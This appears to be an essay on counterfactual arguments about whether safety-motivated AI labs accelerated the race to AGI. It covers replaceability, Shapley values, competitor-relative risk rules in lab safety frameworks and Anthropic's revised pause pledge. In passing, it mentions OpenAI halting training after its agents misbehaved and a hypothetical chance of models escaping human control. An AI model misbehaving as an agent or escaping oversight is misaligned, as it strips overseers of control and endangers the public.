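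The fractions add up to one, so the harder an individual researcher is to replace, the less a new lab adds to the field by hiring. With the lower elasticity of supply, a worker who enters the field adds 0.86 of a job, and each person the lab hires adds only 0.14. On this model, a critic who tells researchers that refusing a job at OpenAI would shrink the field has to accept that most of OpenAI's staff would otherwise have been doing AI research for another employer.

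But the 86 people might have left teams that improved search or translation to join one that trains ever larger models. If N counts only the people trying to build AGI, supply is much more elastic, because a Google researcher can switch without retraining. With a supply elasticity of 10, the same 100 hires add 77 people. Whether OpenAI's hiring in 2016 added a few researchers or several dozen therefore depends on whether N counts everyone in AI or only those working on AGI, and the second count is the relevant one for a race to AGI.

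The formula also applies to chips. Factories take years to build, so a new lab's first large order mostly takes chips from other buyers. Later orders help pay for more factories.

### What the formula leaves out

If Sophie turns the charity down, it still has a post to fill and other applicants to choose from. There was no such opening for a company to build AGI in 2010 or 2015. If Hassabis had stayed in academic research, Thiel would not have gone through a list of other candidates, and could have put the money into something unrelated. By 2023 many investors were looking for an AI lab to back, so a founder who dropped out then was much more like an applicant who turns down a job.

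A lab also shows other people what is possible, which an ordinary employee rarely does. This is why the worker's formula never gives more than one job per worker, while the equivalent figure for a lab has no such limit. Suppose the lab in the example succeeds, and two more labs of the same size open because of it. With the lower elasticity of supply, the three labs' 300 hires add 43 people to the field. The first lab's total effect is therefore 43 people, three times the effect of its own hiring alone.

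One participant in a forum discussion argued that OpenAI had left the world with two leading AGI labs to coordinate instead of one, led more people to believe that researchers should share their AI work with everyone, and encouraged other companies to start building similar systems by publishing its findings on scaling. They conceded that more labs would probably have appeared anyway and that somebody would eventually have published the findings, but thought OpenAI had made both happen sooner.

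Somebody replied that openness could calm a race, because a lab that knows its competitors always publish, and that it will be at worst a few months behind, can stop and think about alignment. They compared this to the verification that the United States and Russia built into their nuclear arms treaties. The first participant agreed that leading labs should share information with each other close to AGI, but objected that publishing for the whole world adds contenders. This objection seems right about induced entry, since an arms treaty lets two existing powers inspect each other without teaching anyone else to build a bomb.

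The hardest problem for the replaceability argument is that some replacements exist only because of the lab they would replace. The second-best applicant for Sophie's job had applied before the charity chose her. By contrast, Anthropic is the obvious candidate to have built something like ChatGPT if OpenAI had not, but its founders came from OpenAI, so a counterfactual that removes OpenAI in 2015 also removes Anthropic. A replacement counts only if it would have existed without the lab in question, and by that standard Google and Facebook are better candidates than most of the start-ups people name.

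### Too much certainty

Karnofsky defended a version of the replaceability argument in 2023. He had published a playbook for reducing the risk from AI, in which he thought a successful and careful lab could help. A commenter objected that such a lab, by staying at the frontier and releasing products, would make the leading company "feel the heat" and hurry. Karnofsky agreed that it would have this effect but expected the effect to be small, because the many players would feel plenty of pressure whatever any one of them did.

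The commenter was sceptical of arguments that "others would have done this bad thing anyway", because they tend to assume too much certainty about the counterfactual. Adding another important competitor has effects that are hard to predict, such as persuading others to invest by showing that it is possible to compete, and some of these effects become visible only afterwards. The commenter also denied that there were lots of players, since nobody else had released anything as capable as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Google had not been a serious competitor for seven months.

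The commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened the time to transformative AI by three to five months over a nine-month period, mainly because OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have. Karnofsky called it a big leap to infer that transformative AI would arrive as many months early as a product did. He argued that research would have continued if ChatGPT had come out later, and that the companies already active had enough money to go at nearly full speed.

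Karnofsky described two ways ChatGPT might have affected investment. It might have caused so much excitement that only time limited how fast people and money could arrive, in which case an earlier release matters a lot. Or investment might depend on how impressive the best available AI is, in which case ChatGPT's release date hardly matters as long as GPT-4 came out when it did. He guessed the truth was in between. The commenter thought the three to five months were a lower bound, because early progress attracts money and talent that produce more progress. Karnofsky couldn't see how bringing a series of inevitable events forward by three months could bring the last one forward by more than that.

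Karnofsky is more convincing about the size of the effect, and the commenter about the reasoning. The estimate of three to five months is a guess, and it treats the earlier arrival of a product as the earlier arrival of AGI. But "lots of players" was a weak premise when two companies were clearly ahead, and Karnofsky had a personal stake in Anthropic through his wife. He did not claim the argument always held. In mid-2022 he was considerably more worried that a careful lab would accelerate the field than he was after ChatGPT's release, when one more competitor seemed likely to do much less damage. So he thought a careful lab became more replaceable within about a year.

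### When either lab would have been enough

Suppose two labs are completely independent, and either one alone would bring some capability forward by three years. Having both also brings it forward by three years, because the second lab only repeats what the first has done.

| Labs that exist | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 years |
| Only lab A | 3 years |
| Only lab B | 3 years |
| Both | 3 years |

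When both labs exist, removing only A changes nothing because B still does the work, and removing only B changes nothing because A still does it. Each lab's marginal effect, the difference made by removing it alone, is therefore zero, but their joint effect, the difference made by removing both, is three years. This is overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough for an outcome.

Each founder can truthfully say that their lab made no difference, and a critic can truthfully say that the two labs together accelerated the race by three years. The founders each compare the actual world with one missing only their own lab, while the critic compares it with one missing both. The founders' claims therefore don't show that the acceleration had no cause.

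Overdetermination also requires that neither lab exists because of the other. If B opened only because A did, removing A before B opens also removes B and changes the date by three years, while removing B still changes nothing. In that case, A's founders could not excuse themselves by pointing to B.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. As with Todd's hit man, neither of them made the victim worse off, yet it would be absurd to conclude that nobody did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

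This principle needs a limit, or it would implicate everybody. If a bystander sneezes while the two men fire, the victim would also have lived if all three had acted differently. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which leaves the bystander out. In the example of the labs, that group is A and B, and it excludes a company that only sold them office furniture.

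Some courts reason in a similar way. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, describes a worker who works in five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine. In some jurisdictions, a court would hold all of them liable anyway, without asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" each company's conduct.

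A founder could reply to Parfit that his gunmen do no good to offset the harm, whereas a lab may do safety research that its rival would not. That difference is real, but it bears on whether the lab did enough good to make up for any acceleration of AGI, not on whether it accelerated AGI. MacAskill's argument for Sophie's petrochemical job similarly relied on the good her donations would do.

### Dividing three years between two labs

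Parfit's principle identifies the group but doesn't divide the three years among its members. The Shapley value is one way to divide them. It gives each actor its average contribution over all the orders in which the actors could have joined. If A joins first, it contributes three years, and if it joins after B, it contributes nothing, so its Shapley value is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 years, the same as B's.

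Sempere (*Shapley values*, EA Forum, 2019) argued that Shapley values are a better measure of impact than the usual one, which is the value of the world with an actor minus its value without that actor. According to the post, the actors' shares always add up to the total, and actors who contribute equally get equal credit.

The usual measure can also overcount. Suppose a capability would have come three years later if either Google's transformer or OpenAI's decision to scale it up had been missing, because neither would have sped up the capability's arrival alone. The measure credits each company with three years, for a total of six, although together they sped it up by only three. Christiano complained about this sort of accounting when he denied that ChatGPT had caused $10 billion of investment. The Shapley value again gives each company 1.5 years.

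The Shapley value also gives a sensible result when one lab prompted another to start. Suppose lab A alone would bring the capability forward by one year, lab B would never start without A, and the two together bring it forward by three years. A contributes one year if it is counted first and three if it is counted second, an average of two. B contributes nothing if it is counted first and two years if it is counted second, an average of one.

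However, using the Shapley value to choose between options can lead to bad decisions. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined a donor with $5,000 and two projects to choose from. The first would save three lives, but it is 99.9 per cent certain to get its money from someone else and can't use more. The second would save one life and has no other donor. A naive Shapley calculation credits the donor with 1.5 lives for the first project and one for the second, so it favours the first, although the donor's money would almost certainly add nothing there.

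The opposite mistake is also possible. Another critic considered a project worth 15 units that needs $1,000 from each of two donors. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5, which is less than the 10 units a donor could produce elsewhere. But if one donor has already paid, the other's $1,000 completes the project and produces all 15. The critic suggested treating people who have already committed as part of the background and calculating Shapley values only for the rest. This is a sensible repair, but when everyone else has committed, it gives the same result as the ordinary counterfactual.

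Parfit had made much the same objection to dividing a total. In his example, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners, and five people are available. If I join the first three, my share is 25 lives. If I go elsewhere, I can save ten people on my own, and the fifth person will take my place on the platform. I should go elsewhere, because then 110 people live instead of 100.

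Suppose labs A and B have already brought a capability forward by three years, and the founders of lab C are deciding whether to open. Any of the three labs could have brought it forward that much alone. The Shapley value assigns C responsibility for one year, although opening C would not bring the capability any closer. It also cuts the shares of A and B from 1.5 years to one, so A's founders would look better every time another careless competitor appeared.

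Calculating the Shapley value also requires an outcome for every possible combination of actors. With DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, there are eight combinations, and only the one with all three labs happened. The Shapley value divides an acceleration among the labs, but someone has to estimate that acceleration by other means first.

The Shapley value is more useful for judging a record afterwards than for choosing what to do next. But a group that coordinates its decisions can treat itself as a single actor, and then its Shapley value equals its ordinary counterfactual effect. The founders of the safety-motivated labs were never one group, but some of them shared funders, advisers and friends. They could have asked whether any of them should start a lab, and the answer would have depended on the labs' joint effect.

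### Labs that compare themselves with each other

AI companies now use replaceability in their own safety rules. Most of the largest have published safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company would then take. A company may measure a model's marginal risk, meaning how much the model adds to the risk in some baseline, instead of its absolute risk. This is usually reasonable, since a chatbot that repeats information found in any library adds little danger. It becomes a problem when the baseline includes competitors' models.

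By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies referred in some way to risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision had drawn criticism. To use it, OpenAI would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

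Meta's rule is the clearest example of the problem with overdetermination. Meta said a model reaches its critical threshold only if a given catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies each release a model that could help someone carry out the same attack, neither model meets that test, just as neither A nor B made a difference to the date. Meta did not explain how it would apply the rule, so the rule may be stricter in practice.

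*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned in June 2024, before most of these provisions appeared, that if companies take into account the risk they expect from their competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards above the other developer's only partly addresses this problem, because a company could keep such a promise and still lower its safeguards most of the way to the worst competitor's level.

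Williams and colleagues doubted that a company could establish the facts needed to justify lowering its precautions. It would need to know that a competitor's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, but companies keep some of their safeguards secret. They pointed out that in May 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether its own model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed a threshold. A company under commercial pressure may also overrate its own precautions and underrate those of other companies.

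Even with perfect information, total risk stays the same only under special conditions. A terrorist seeking help with a weapon would have to know which model is the most dangerous, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. For accidents the argument is weaker still, because more people use unsafe products when more companies sell them. If each of two models has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent. Williams and colleagues remarked that an airline would have trouble persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

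An argument from replaceability can hold for the date of AGI and still fail for the risk from it. In the example of the two labs, the second lab adds nothing because a capability can arrive only once, but a second careless lab can cause a second disaster. This is a much stronger objection to replaceability than the general complaint that counterfactuals are uncertain.

The baseline can also change over time. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper, separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers were inconsistent about which they used. With a post-AI baseline, each model can look acceptably safe while the total risk grows. If every new model adds 10 per cent to the risk from the most dangerous existing model, and every company's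 rule allows an increase of that size, then after ten releases the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was.

The paper recommended that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Developers were still using different baselines in April 2026, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

### Anthropic's changed pledge

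Anthropic had gone furthest in the other direction. In the first version of its responsible scaling policy, in September 2023, it committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

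Anthropic explained the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a collective action problem, in which all parties would do better by acting together but none gains by acting alone. It argued that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

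Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures are as strong. It makes no promise to wait when a careless competitor is close behind or ahead, the situation that originally worried people most.

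*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, another GovAI analysis, by Williams and Freund, argues that the change was smaller than it looked. The old policy already had an escape clause, at first only for an extreme emergency and, from October 2024, for when any competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic used to start with strong precautions that it could weaken if others were careless, whereas it now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it is well ahead.

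Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused, and that if it had kept the pledge, it would have been tempted to claim that its own contribution to the risk was small, so they preferred an honest policy with more disclosure. If Anthropic now justifies going ahead while the overall risk is high by comparing itself with competitors, it has to publish what it knows about them, and its board and a separate trust have to approve. Williams and Freund still feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

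Williams and Freund's most interesting objection is that a real pause would have been a credible sign of danger and could have prompted governments or other companies to act. In its argument, Anthropic treats its competitors' speed as fixed, so that a pause would only make it fall behind. But if a lab's products can draw competitors into a race, its restraint might also lead some of them to leave it.

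There is now a little evidence on how competitors respond to Anthropic's restraint. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and at the end of November it delayed its next pretraining run. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Altman and Brockman proposed their limits on AI systems within hours. A proposal demands much less than a pause, and OpenAI had already stopped some of its own training after its agents misbehaved, so the episode doesn't show that Anthropic's restraint spreads. But it doesn't fit the view that competitors ignore what Anthropic does.

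In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that a company run on Anthropic's principles could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". That is an explicit baseline, which few people in this debate provide. He also acknowledged that Anthropic pulls other companies towards better practices most strongly when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

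This admission limits how far Anthropic can use replaceability in its defence. If its hiring and policies change what OpenAI and Google do about safety, its products presumably change how fast those companies go. Its defenders therefore have to argue that its influence on their precautions outweighs its influence on their speed, and Amodei's evidence for that is mostly his own account of other companies copying practices that had attracted recruits.

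### Where the argument does hold

The replaceability argument works well when discoveries are nearly simultaneous. Alexander Graham Bell's patent application for the telephone and a notice from Elisha Gray reached the US patent office on the same day in 1876. If Bell had given up the year before, people would have had telephones at about the same time, because Gray was already at work, didn't need Bell's example, and was close to finishing. A lab whose competitor meets those three conditions can't have brought a capability forward by more than its lead over that competitor.

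OpenAI's o1 comes fairly close to being replaceable, since DeepSeek was already doing similar work and was only months behind. GPT-3 doesn't, since the other organisations that built such models had already seen GPT-3. Legg's remark that researchers keep finding someone else about to publish the same idea is good evidence about ideas, which cost little to try. It is weaker evidence about training runs that cost millions, because a lab can have the idea without paying for the run.

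The argument also holds fairly well for one marginal hire by an existing lab. When a lab with 1,000 researchers hires one more, it gives investors no new reason to fund AI and leads no competitor to open. At the lower elasticity of supply used above, the hire reduces other employers' staff by six-sevenths of a researcher on average. Someone who takes a job in office software or recruitment at a lab with many applicants can be fairly sure that somebody similar would otherwise have done the work.

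But doing this calculation for each of a lab's thousand employees doesn't show that the lab is replaceable. In each calculation, one employee leaves and the other 999 stay, along with the company's money, computers and plans. If the whole company were removed, all of these would go with it, and there would be no job for the next applicant to fill.

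## The four verdicts compared, and which baseline fits which question

Comparing the four baselines side by side takes numbers, and nobody has measured the real ones, so the example below uses invented ones.

### An invented example

In this invented example, the actual world has 400 safety researchers working for ten years before AGI arrives, a total of 4,000 researcher-years. The other worlds start from the same date. Without the safety-motivated labs, only 100 people work on safety and AGI takes three years longer. With different founders, AGI still takes ten years, but the companies pay for half as many safety researchers. AGI takes two years longer than in the actual world if Google works alone, and five years longer if universities lead the field.

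| World | Safety researchers | Years to AGI | Researcher-years | Acceleration caused by the labs | Firms competing in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 400 | 10 | 4,000 | – | 5 |
| No safety-motivated labs | 100 | 13 | 1,300 | 3 years | 3 |
| Different founders | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | None | 5 |
| Google alone | 200 | 12 | 2,400 | 2 years | 1 |
| University-led field | 200 | 15 | 3,000 | 5 years | 0 |

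The labs accelerated AGI relative to three of the baselines, but not the one with different founders, which assumes AGI arrives on the same date. They do better on safety work than all four baselines, even the university-led field, where researchers have 50% more time.

That last result depends on a guess about how many safety researchers the university-led field would have had. With 300, it would have done 4,500 researcher-years of work, 500 more than in the actual world. The two worlds tie at 4,000 ÷ 15, or about 267 researchers, and nobody can say whether a field that never existed would have employed 260 people or 275. The assumption of a constant headcount also matters, because a field that began with 100 safety researchers and gained 25 a year would average about 290 over fifteen years, enough to exceed the actual world's total.

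The other three results on safety work are more robust. To match the actual world, a lone Google would need 333 safety researchers instead of 200, companies with different founders would need 400 instead of 200, and the world without the labs would need 308 instead of 100.

If competition makes developers careless, as it usually does in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the labs look worse than three of the baselines on the number of competing firms. Someone who mainly fears one company controlling AGI would reverse the ranking in that column and count Google alone as the worst case.

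A count of researcher-years leaves out when the work happens. Suppose a year's work before good language models exist is worth a tenth of a year's work after, and that these models appear five years before AGI in both worlds. The actual world's 400 researchers then do 400 × 5.5 = 2,200 useful researcher-years, and the 300 in the university-led field do 300 × 6 = 1,800, so the labs are ahead again. If the university-led field got its language models seven years before AGI, its total would be 300 × 7.8 = 2,340, and the labs would be behind.

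The count also assumes that everybody agrees on who is a safety researcher. In Manheim's *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, a hospital chain finds that its AI agents write discharge plans in jargon, which nurses copy out without fully understanding, and fixes this by making everyone use a template. Vendors stop advertising "safety" and sell "variance control". Plenty of people in that world work on making models behave, but hardly any ask whether a much more capable model would still be controllable. The number of safety researchers there could be in the thousands or close to zero, depending on whether the first kind of work counts.

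The total also doesn't show whether anyone used the research. A company in a hurry may ignore 4,000 researcher-years of good advice, while a government with time to write laws may benefit greatly from 1,300.

### What makes a counterfactual a good one

Some of these imagined worlds are more plausible than others. Political scientists and historians face the same difficulty when they ask what caused a war. *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) proposes criteria for judging counterfactual arguments, and *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) revises and extends them.

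One criterion for a baseline is that it should change as little of history as possible. A historian can easily imagine 1914 without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, because the plot was more likely to fail than to succeed. It is much harder to imagine a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 and ask whether there would still have been a Cold War, because whatever had made the country democratic would have changed many other things, more than anyone could trace.

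By this test, Google alone is the best of the four baselines, because Altman, by his own account, almost didn't start OpenAI. Manheim's world is more like the democratic Soviet Union, because Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hinton and Russell would all have had to think or behave differently. The university-led field could resemble either one, depending on when it diverges from actual history. It requires large changes if no company ever took an interest in AGI, but only one if OpenAI decided in 2019 not to pay for GPT-3.

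The baseline with different founders changes nearly everything about the company, though it too looks like a small change. A start-up has no staff, money or rules until its founders supply them. Levy thinks that swapping one leader for another is often a good counterfactual, because an election can replace a president and leave the rest of the state as it was. The idea applies better to November 2023, when OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman and he might not have returned. The company would then have stayed much as it was under someone else.

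Even a well-chosen change may make little difference. Levy cites the political scientist Frank Harvey, who argued that Al Gore would probably have invaded Iraq if he had won the 2000 election, because of his beliefs, his likely advisers and the pressures on him. Someone else running OpenAI in 2024 would have faced the same investors and competitors as Altman.

What would have happened without OpenAI also depends on why it is absent. Virmajoki's *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (2020) gives the example of a kitchen without oatmeal. If nobody has been shopping, there is probably no bread either, but if the children have eaten all the oatmeal, there is still bread. Similarly, if OpenAI had never opened because Google outbid it for Sutskever and the others, Google would have been stronger. If OpenAI's backers had kept their money instead, the researchers would still have been looking for somewhere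 to work on AGI. Virmajoki doesn't find this worry serious, since one can suppose the oatmeal gone and leave the rest of the kitchen unchanged. That works for the oatmeal, but anyone who supposes OpenAI gone still has to say where its researchers went.

The philosopher David Lewis made the idea of a small change precise in *Counterfactuals* (1973). On his account, "if OpenAI had not existed, Google would have been careful" is true if some world with no OpenAI and a careful Google is closer to the actual world than any world with no OpenAI and a careless Google. It is also trivially true if OpenAI's absence is impossible. *Counterfactual Conditionals* (Dohrn 2020) treats this approach, which Lewis shared with Robert Stalnaker, as orthodox.

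Lewis's definition doesn't settle the argument, because people can disagree about which world is closer. A critic might think the Google of 2015 had no reason to hurry, so a world with a careful Google is closer. A defender might point to Page's reported indifference to human survival and say the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* describes disputes about the general rules any such ranking must follow, but general rules can't establish what Google would have done.

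Counterfactuals also become less reliable the further they go from the divergence date. If an argument needs five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance that all five happen is about 33 per cent. So a claim about when something like ChatGPT would have appeared deserves more confidence than a claim about AGI that rests on it. Levy allows an exception for some trends, such as the value of the stock market, which are easier to predict over decades than over days. People who expect the price of computing to determine when AGI arrives are in effect treating AI as another exception.

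Sometimes history would have turned out much the same without a particular event. Many people have seen the Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 as an important cause of escalation in Vietnam, but McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars" and that anyone who missed one could expect another shortly.

Levy thinks the First World War might have been like this. If the archduke had survived, Germany's leaders would still have watched Russia grow stronger, and by 1917 they would have had even more reason to fight before it was too late. The Google-alone scenario has the same weakness. A small change in 2015 would be enough to bring it about, but Musk would still have feared Google in 2016, and in 2018 he was ready to build a competitor at Tesla.

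The assumptions must also be compatible with each other, a requirement philosophers call cotenability. A defender of the labs violates this requirement by saying both that the safety mission attracted unusually good staff and that a lab without it would have been just as fast. A critic violates it by assuming that people would have feared AGI just as much but that none of those who feared it would have started a company. The usual example in the historical literature comes from a study of railroads.

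### Fogel's railroads

In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel asked how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 if nobody had built railroads. Most historians thought railroads had been indispensable. They could point out that boats carried six times as much freight as railroads in the early 1850s, but railroads carried five times as much as boats in 1889.

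Fogel explained in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962) that if canals and railroads provided nearly the same service, a railroad that was only slightly cheaper could take almost all of a canal's traffic. Winning that traffic therefore doesn't show that railroads mattered much. Similarly, ChatGPT's popularity shows that people preferred it to what else was available in 2022, but not how long they would have waited for something almost as good.

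Fogel measured what he called the social saving, the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without railroads. He knew that this exaggerated the importance of railroads, because without them people would have grown different crops in different places. He estimated the saving at 0.6 per cent of gross national product for the long-distance trade in wheat, corn, beef and pork from Midwestern markets to those of the East and South.

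For shorter journeys, mainly from farms to nearby markets, he tried two methods. One priced transport by wagon and water, using a sample of counties in the North Atlantic region. The other looked at how much farmland would have been too far from water to be worth farming. Davis, an economic historian who reviewed the book, gives the results as shares of gross national product:

| Method | Existing canals and roads only | With new canals and better roads |
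|---|---|---|
| Cost of transport | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Value of lost farmland | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The railroads are the same in both columns, but Fogel's estimate of their effect falls by more than half once he includes canals that nobody built because the railroads had made them pointless. Three quarters of the lost land value was in Illinois, Iowa, Nebraska and Kansas, and a fairly small extension of the canals would have brought all the lost land back into use.

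Adding the 0.6 per cent for long-distance trade to the 2.1 per cent in the table gives 2.7 per cent, the upper bound that Hornbeck (2025) attributes to Fogel in *Amplified Gains from Transportation*. If the unbuilt canals had been dug and the roads improved, the total would be 1.6 per cent. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* reports Fogel's figure for the railroads' whole contribution as 5 per cent at most. According to Davis, the main conclusion is that without railroads, Americans would have reached the average income of 1 January 1890 by 31 March.

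Fogel's baseline for American railroads included canals that might have been built without them. The equivalent for a lab is the projects that other people would have started without the lab. Perhaps Google would have released a chatbot in 2024, or Facebook would have hired OpenAI's researchers and let them train a large model. A baseline that includes only the competitors that really existed leaves these projects out, so it can exaggerate the lab's effect. It can also understate the effect, because some of those competitors exist only because of the lab. Fogel had less of the second problem, because America's canals didn't depend on its railroads.

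Fogel also suggested that without railroads, inventors might have developed the internal combustion engine and the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that the technology needed for cars would have made railroads possible too. The claim that Google would have discovered scaling by itself, because the idea was already circulating, has a similar problem, since the same idea might have led other people to start something like OpenAI. Virmajoki thinks the objection is mistaken, because one can remove a single thing and keep every theory about how the world works. Removing only OpenAI is a good way to measure what it did, but it may not describe a past that could have lasted.

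A later working paper by Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg, reported in ITIF's *US GDP Would Have Been 25 Percent Lower in 1890 Without Railroads* (2020), put the loss at 24.8 per cent, about nine times Fogel's 2.7. The estimates differ mainly because of how they value railroads, not because of the canals. Fogel counted the transport costs that railroads saved, which works if the rest of the economy is already using its resources well. Hornbeck argues that the gains can be much larger when it isn't, because railroads then also help productive businesses expand, and the country produces more without inventing anything new. Estimates for AI labs can differ for a similar reason, if one person counts only how much sooner a chatbot appeared and another also counts the money and people it drew into the field.

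A new railroad may affect even the counties it doesn't reach, so comparing counties with and without a railroad would give the wrong answer. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) instead calculated how each county's access to markets changed as the whole network grew. Comparing Meta with Anthropic has the same problem, because Anthropic may already have changed Meta. Nobody has yet found an equivalent of market access for AI companies.

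### Choosing the baseline that suits one's side

When people have this much freedom to choose a counterfactual, they tend to pick one that supports their view. Levy calls these "counterfactuals of convenience" and suggests they are very old. The Roman historian Livy argued that Alexander the Great would have lost if he had invaded Rome, and some scholars think he was really criticising people who put great men above republics. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals.

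On the critics' side, a contributor to *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* was reasonably confident that no major organisation outside the three labs had a solid roadmap to AGI. If the labs closed, the contributor thought there were decent odds that the vision of AGI would fade, as great start-up ideas do when their founders give up. In effect, this baseline leaves out the substitutes that others would have built. The researchers would still have known how to train large models, and investors would have been happy to fund them, since by the contributor's own account language models were "all the hype". The contributor could reply that language models are not AGI and that most investors don't care about the difference. That may have been true of investors then, but the reply assumes that nobody would have learned anything from the models being funded.

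Manheim's story is convenient for the labs' defenders because the race starts late but finishes so fast that the delay doesn't help. Besides the licensing of ASML's technology, he has training datasets grow from trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words that a model reads) to quintillions within months, a millionfold increase. A critic could just as easily have written a version with the usual shortage of chips and data, which might have given people several more years.

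Fogel had a good remedy for this. Davis notes that when Fogel had to guess, he chose assumptions that counted against his own conclusion. For example, he assumed that canal freight would never get cheaper, although larger canals might have lowered the price. This made railroads look more important, and he still found that they hadn't mattered very much.

Each side can test its case on the university-led field in the invented example by assuming the number less helpful to it. The labs come out ahead when a critic assumes 200 safety researchers and behind when a defender assumes 300, so neither side can claim to win the comparison on safety work. The defender does much better when the baseline is the world without the labs, since even 250 safety researchers there would do only 3,250 researcher-years of work.

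Predictions could also help. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) observes that few historians have considered making explicit predictions and testing them. Musk's lawsuit made many of OpenAI's early emails public, and another case could reveal Google's plans from 2019. Someone who thinks Google was about to train a model as large as GPT-3 could write down now what they expect the budgets to show. If the documents showed that nobody had asked for the money, this would be much better evidence than another argument about which ideas were already circulating.

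### Which question needs which baseline

Anyone assigning blame for a decision should compare it with the choices available at the time. The historian Niall Ferguson would allow only alternatives that people at the time actually considered. For OpenAI's founders in 2015, that means Google leading alone, because Altman's email to Musk compared starting a new project with leaving AI to Google. Another historian, Paul Schroeder, would add alternatives they could have seen but didn't, such as a non-profit that did safety research and left AGI to others. The university-led field doesn't belong on either list, since nobody at OpenAI could have closed DeepMind.

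The founders should also be judged on what they could have known at the time. Musk's recent remark that founding OpenAI sped up AI was made in hindsight. It may be true, but it doesn't show that founding OpenAI was a mistake in 2015, when Sutskever and others still thought ideas mattered more than big computers. However, the founders could easily have foreseen that a well-funded competitor might make Google hurry.

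Anthropic's founders faced a different choice. OpenAI already existed in 2020, so the relevant alternatives were to stay there or work elsewhere.

If the question is whether a whole community deserves blame or credit, the baseline should be a world without any of the safety-motivated labs, because that removes everything the community contributed. Removing one lab at a time could make each look harmless even if they were harmful together. The Shapley value can then divide the total among the labs. The same baseline must be used for both blame and credit, so in the invented example, anyone who blames the community for losing three years must also credit it with 2,700 extra researcher-years of safety work.

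A commenter on Akash's post wrote, "Counterfactuals and uncertainties aside, the AI Safety community has created the AGI race," but the claim that somebody created the race is itself a counterfactual. Its baseline, a world without the AI safety community, also changes the most history, so an honest answer would be a wide range. Since a community doesn't make decisions as a body, it makes more sense to blame particular people for particular decisions, such as investing in DeepMind or encouraging worried researchers to work at OpenAI.

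The remaining two baselines suit narrower questions. The baseline with different founders is the right one for asking whether the founders' fear of AGI made their companies more careful. The baseline with a university-led field is useful for asking what effect the early bet on scale had, whoever made it.

A funder choosing a grant in 2026 doesn't need any of the four verdicts, because the labs already exist and the choice is between the grant and the next best use of the same money. Suppose that in the invented example nine of the ten years have passed, so 3,600 researcher-years of safety work are already done. A grant could pay for 20 more safety researchers inside a lab for the last year. The same money could pay for 25 people outside, who would have worse access to models and achieve perhaps 70 per cent as much each. The lab grant adds 20 researcher-years and the other adds the equivalent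 of 17.5, so the funder should narrowly prefer the lab. The 3,600 researcher-years are the same under either grant, so they don't affect the choice, whether or not founding the lab was a mistake.

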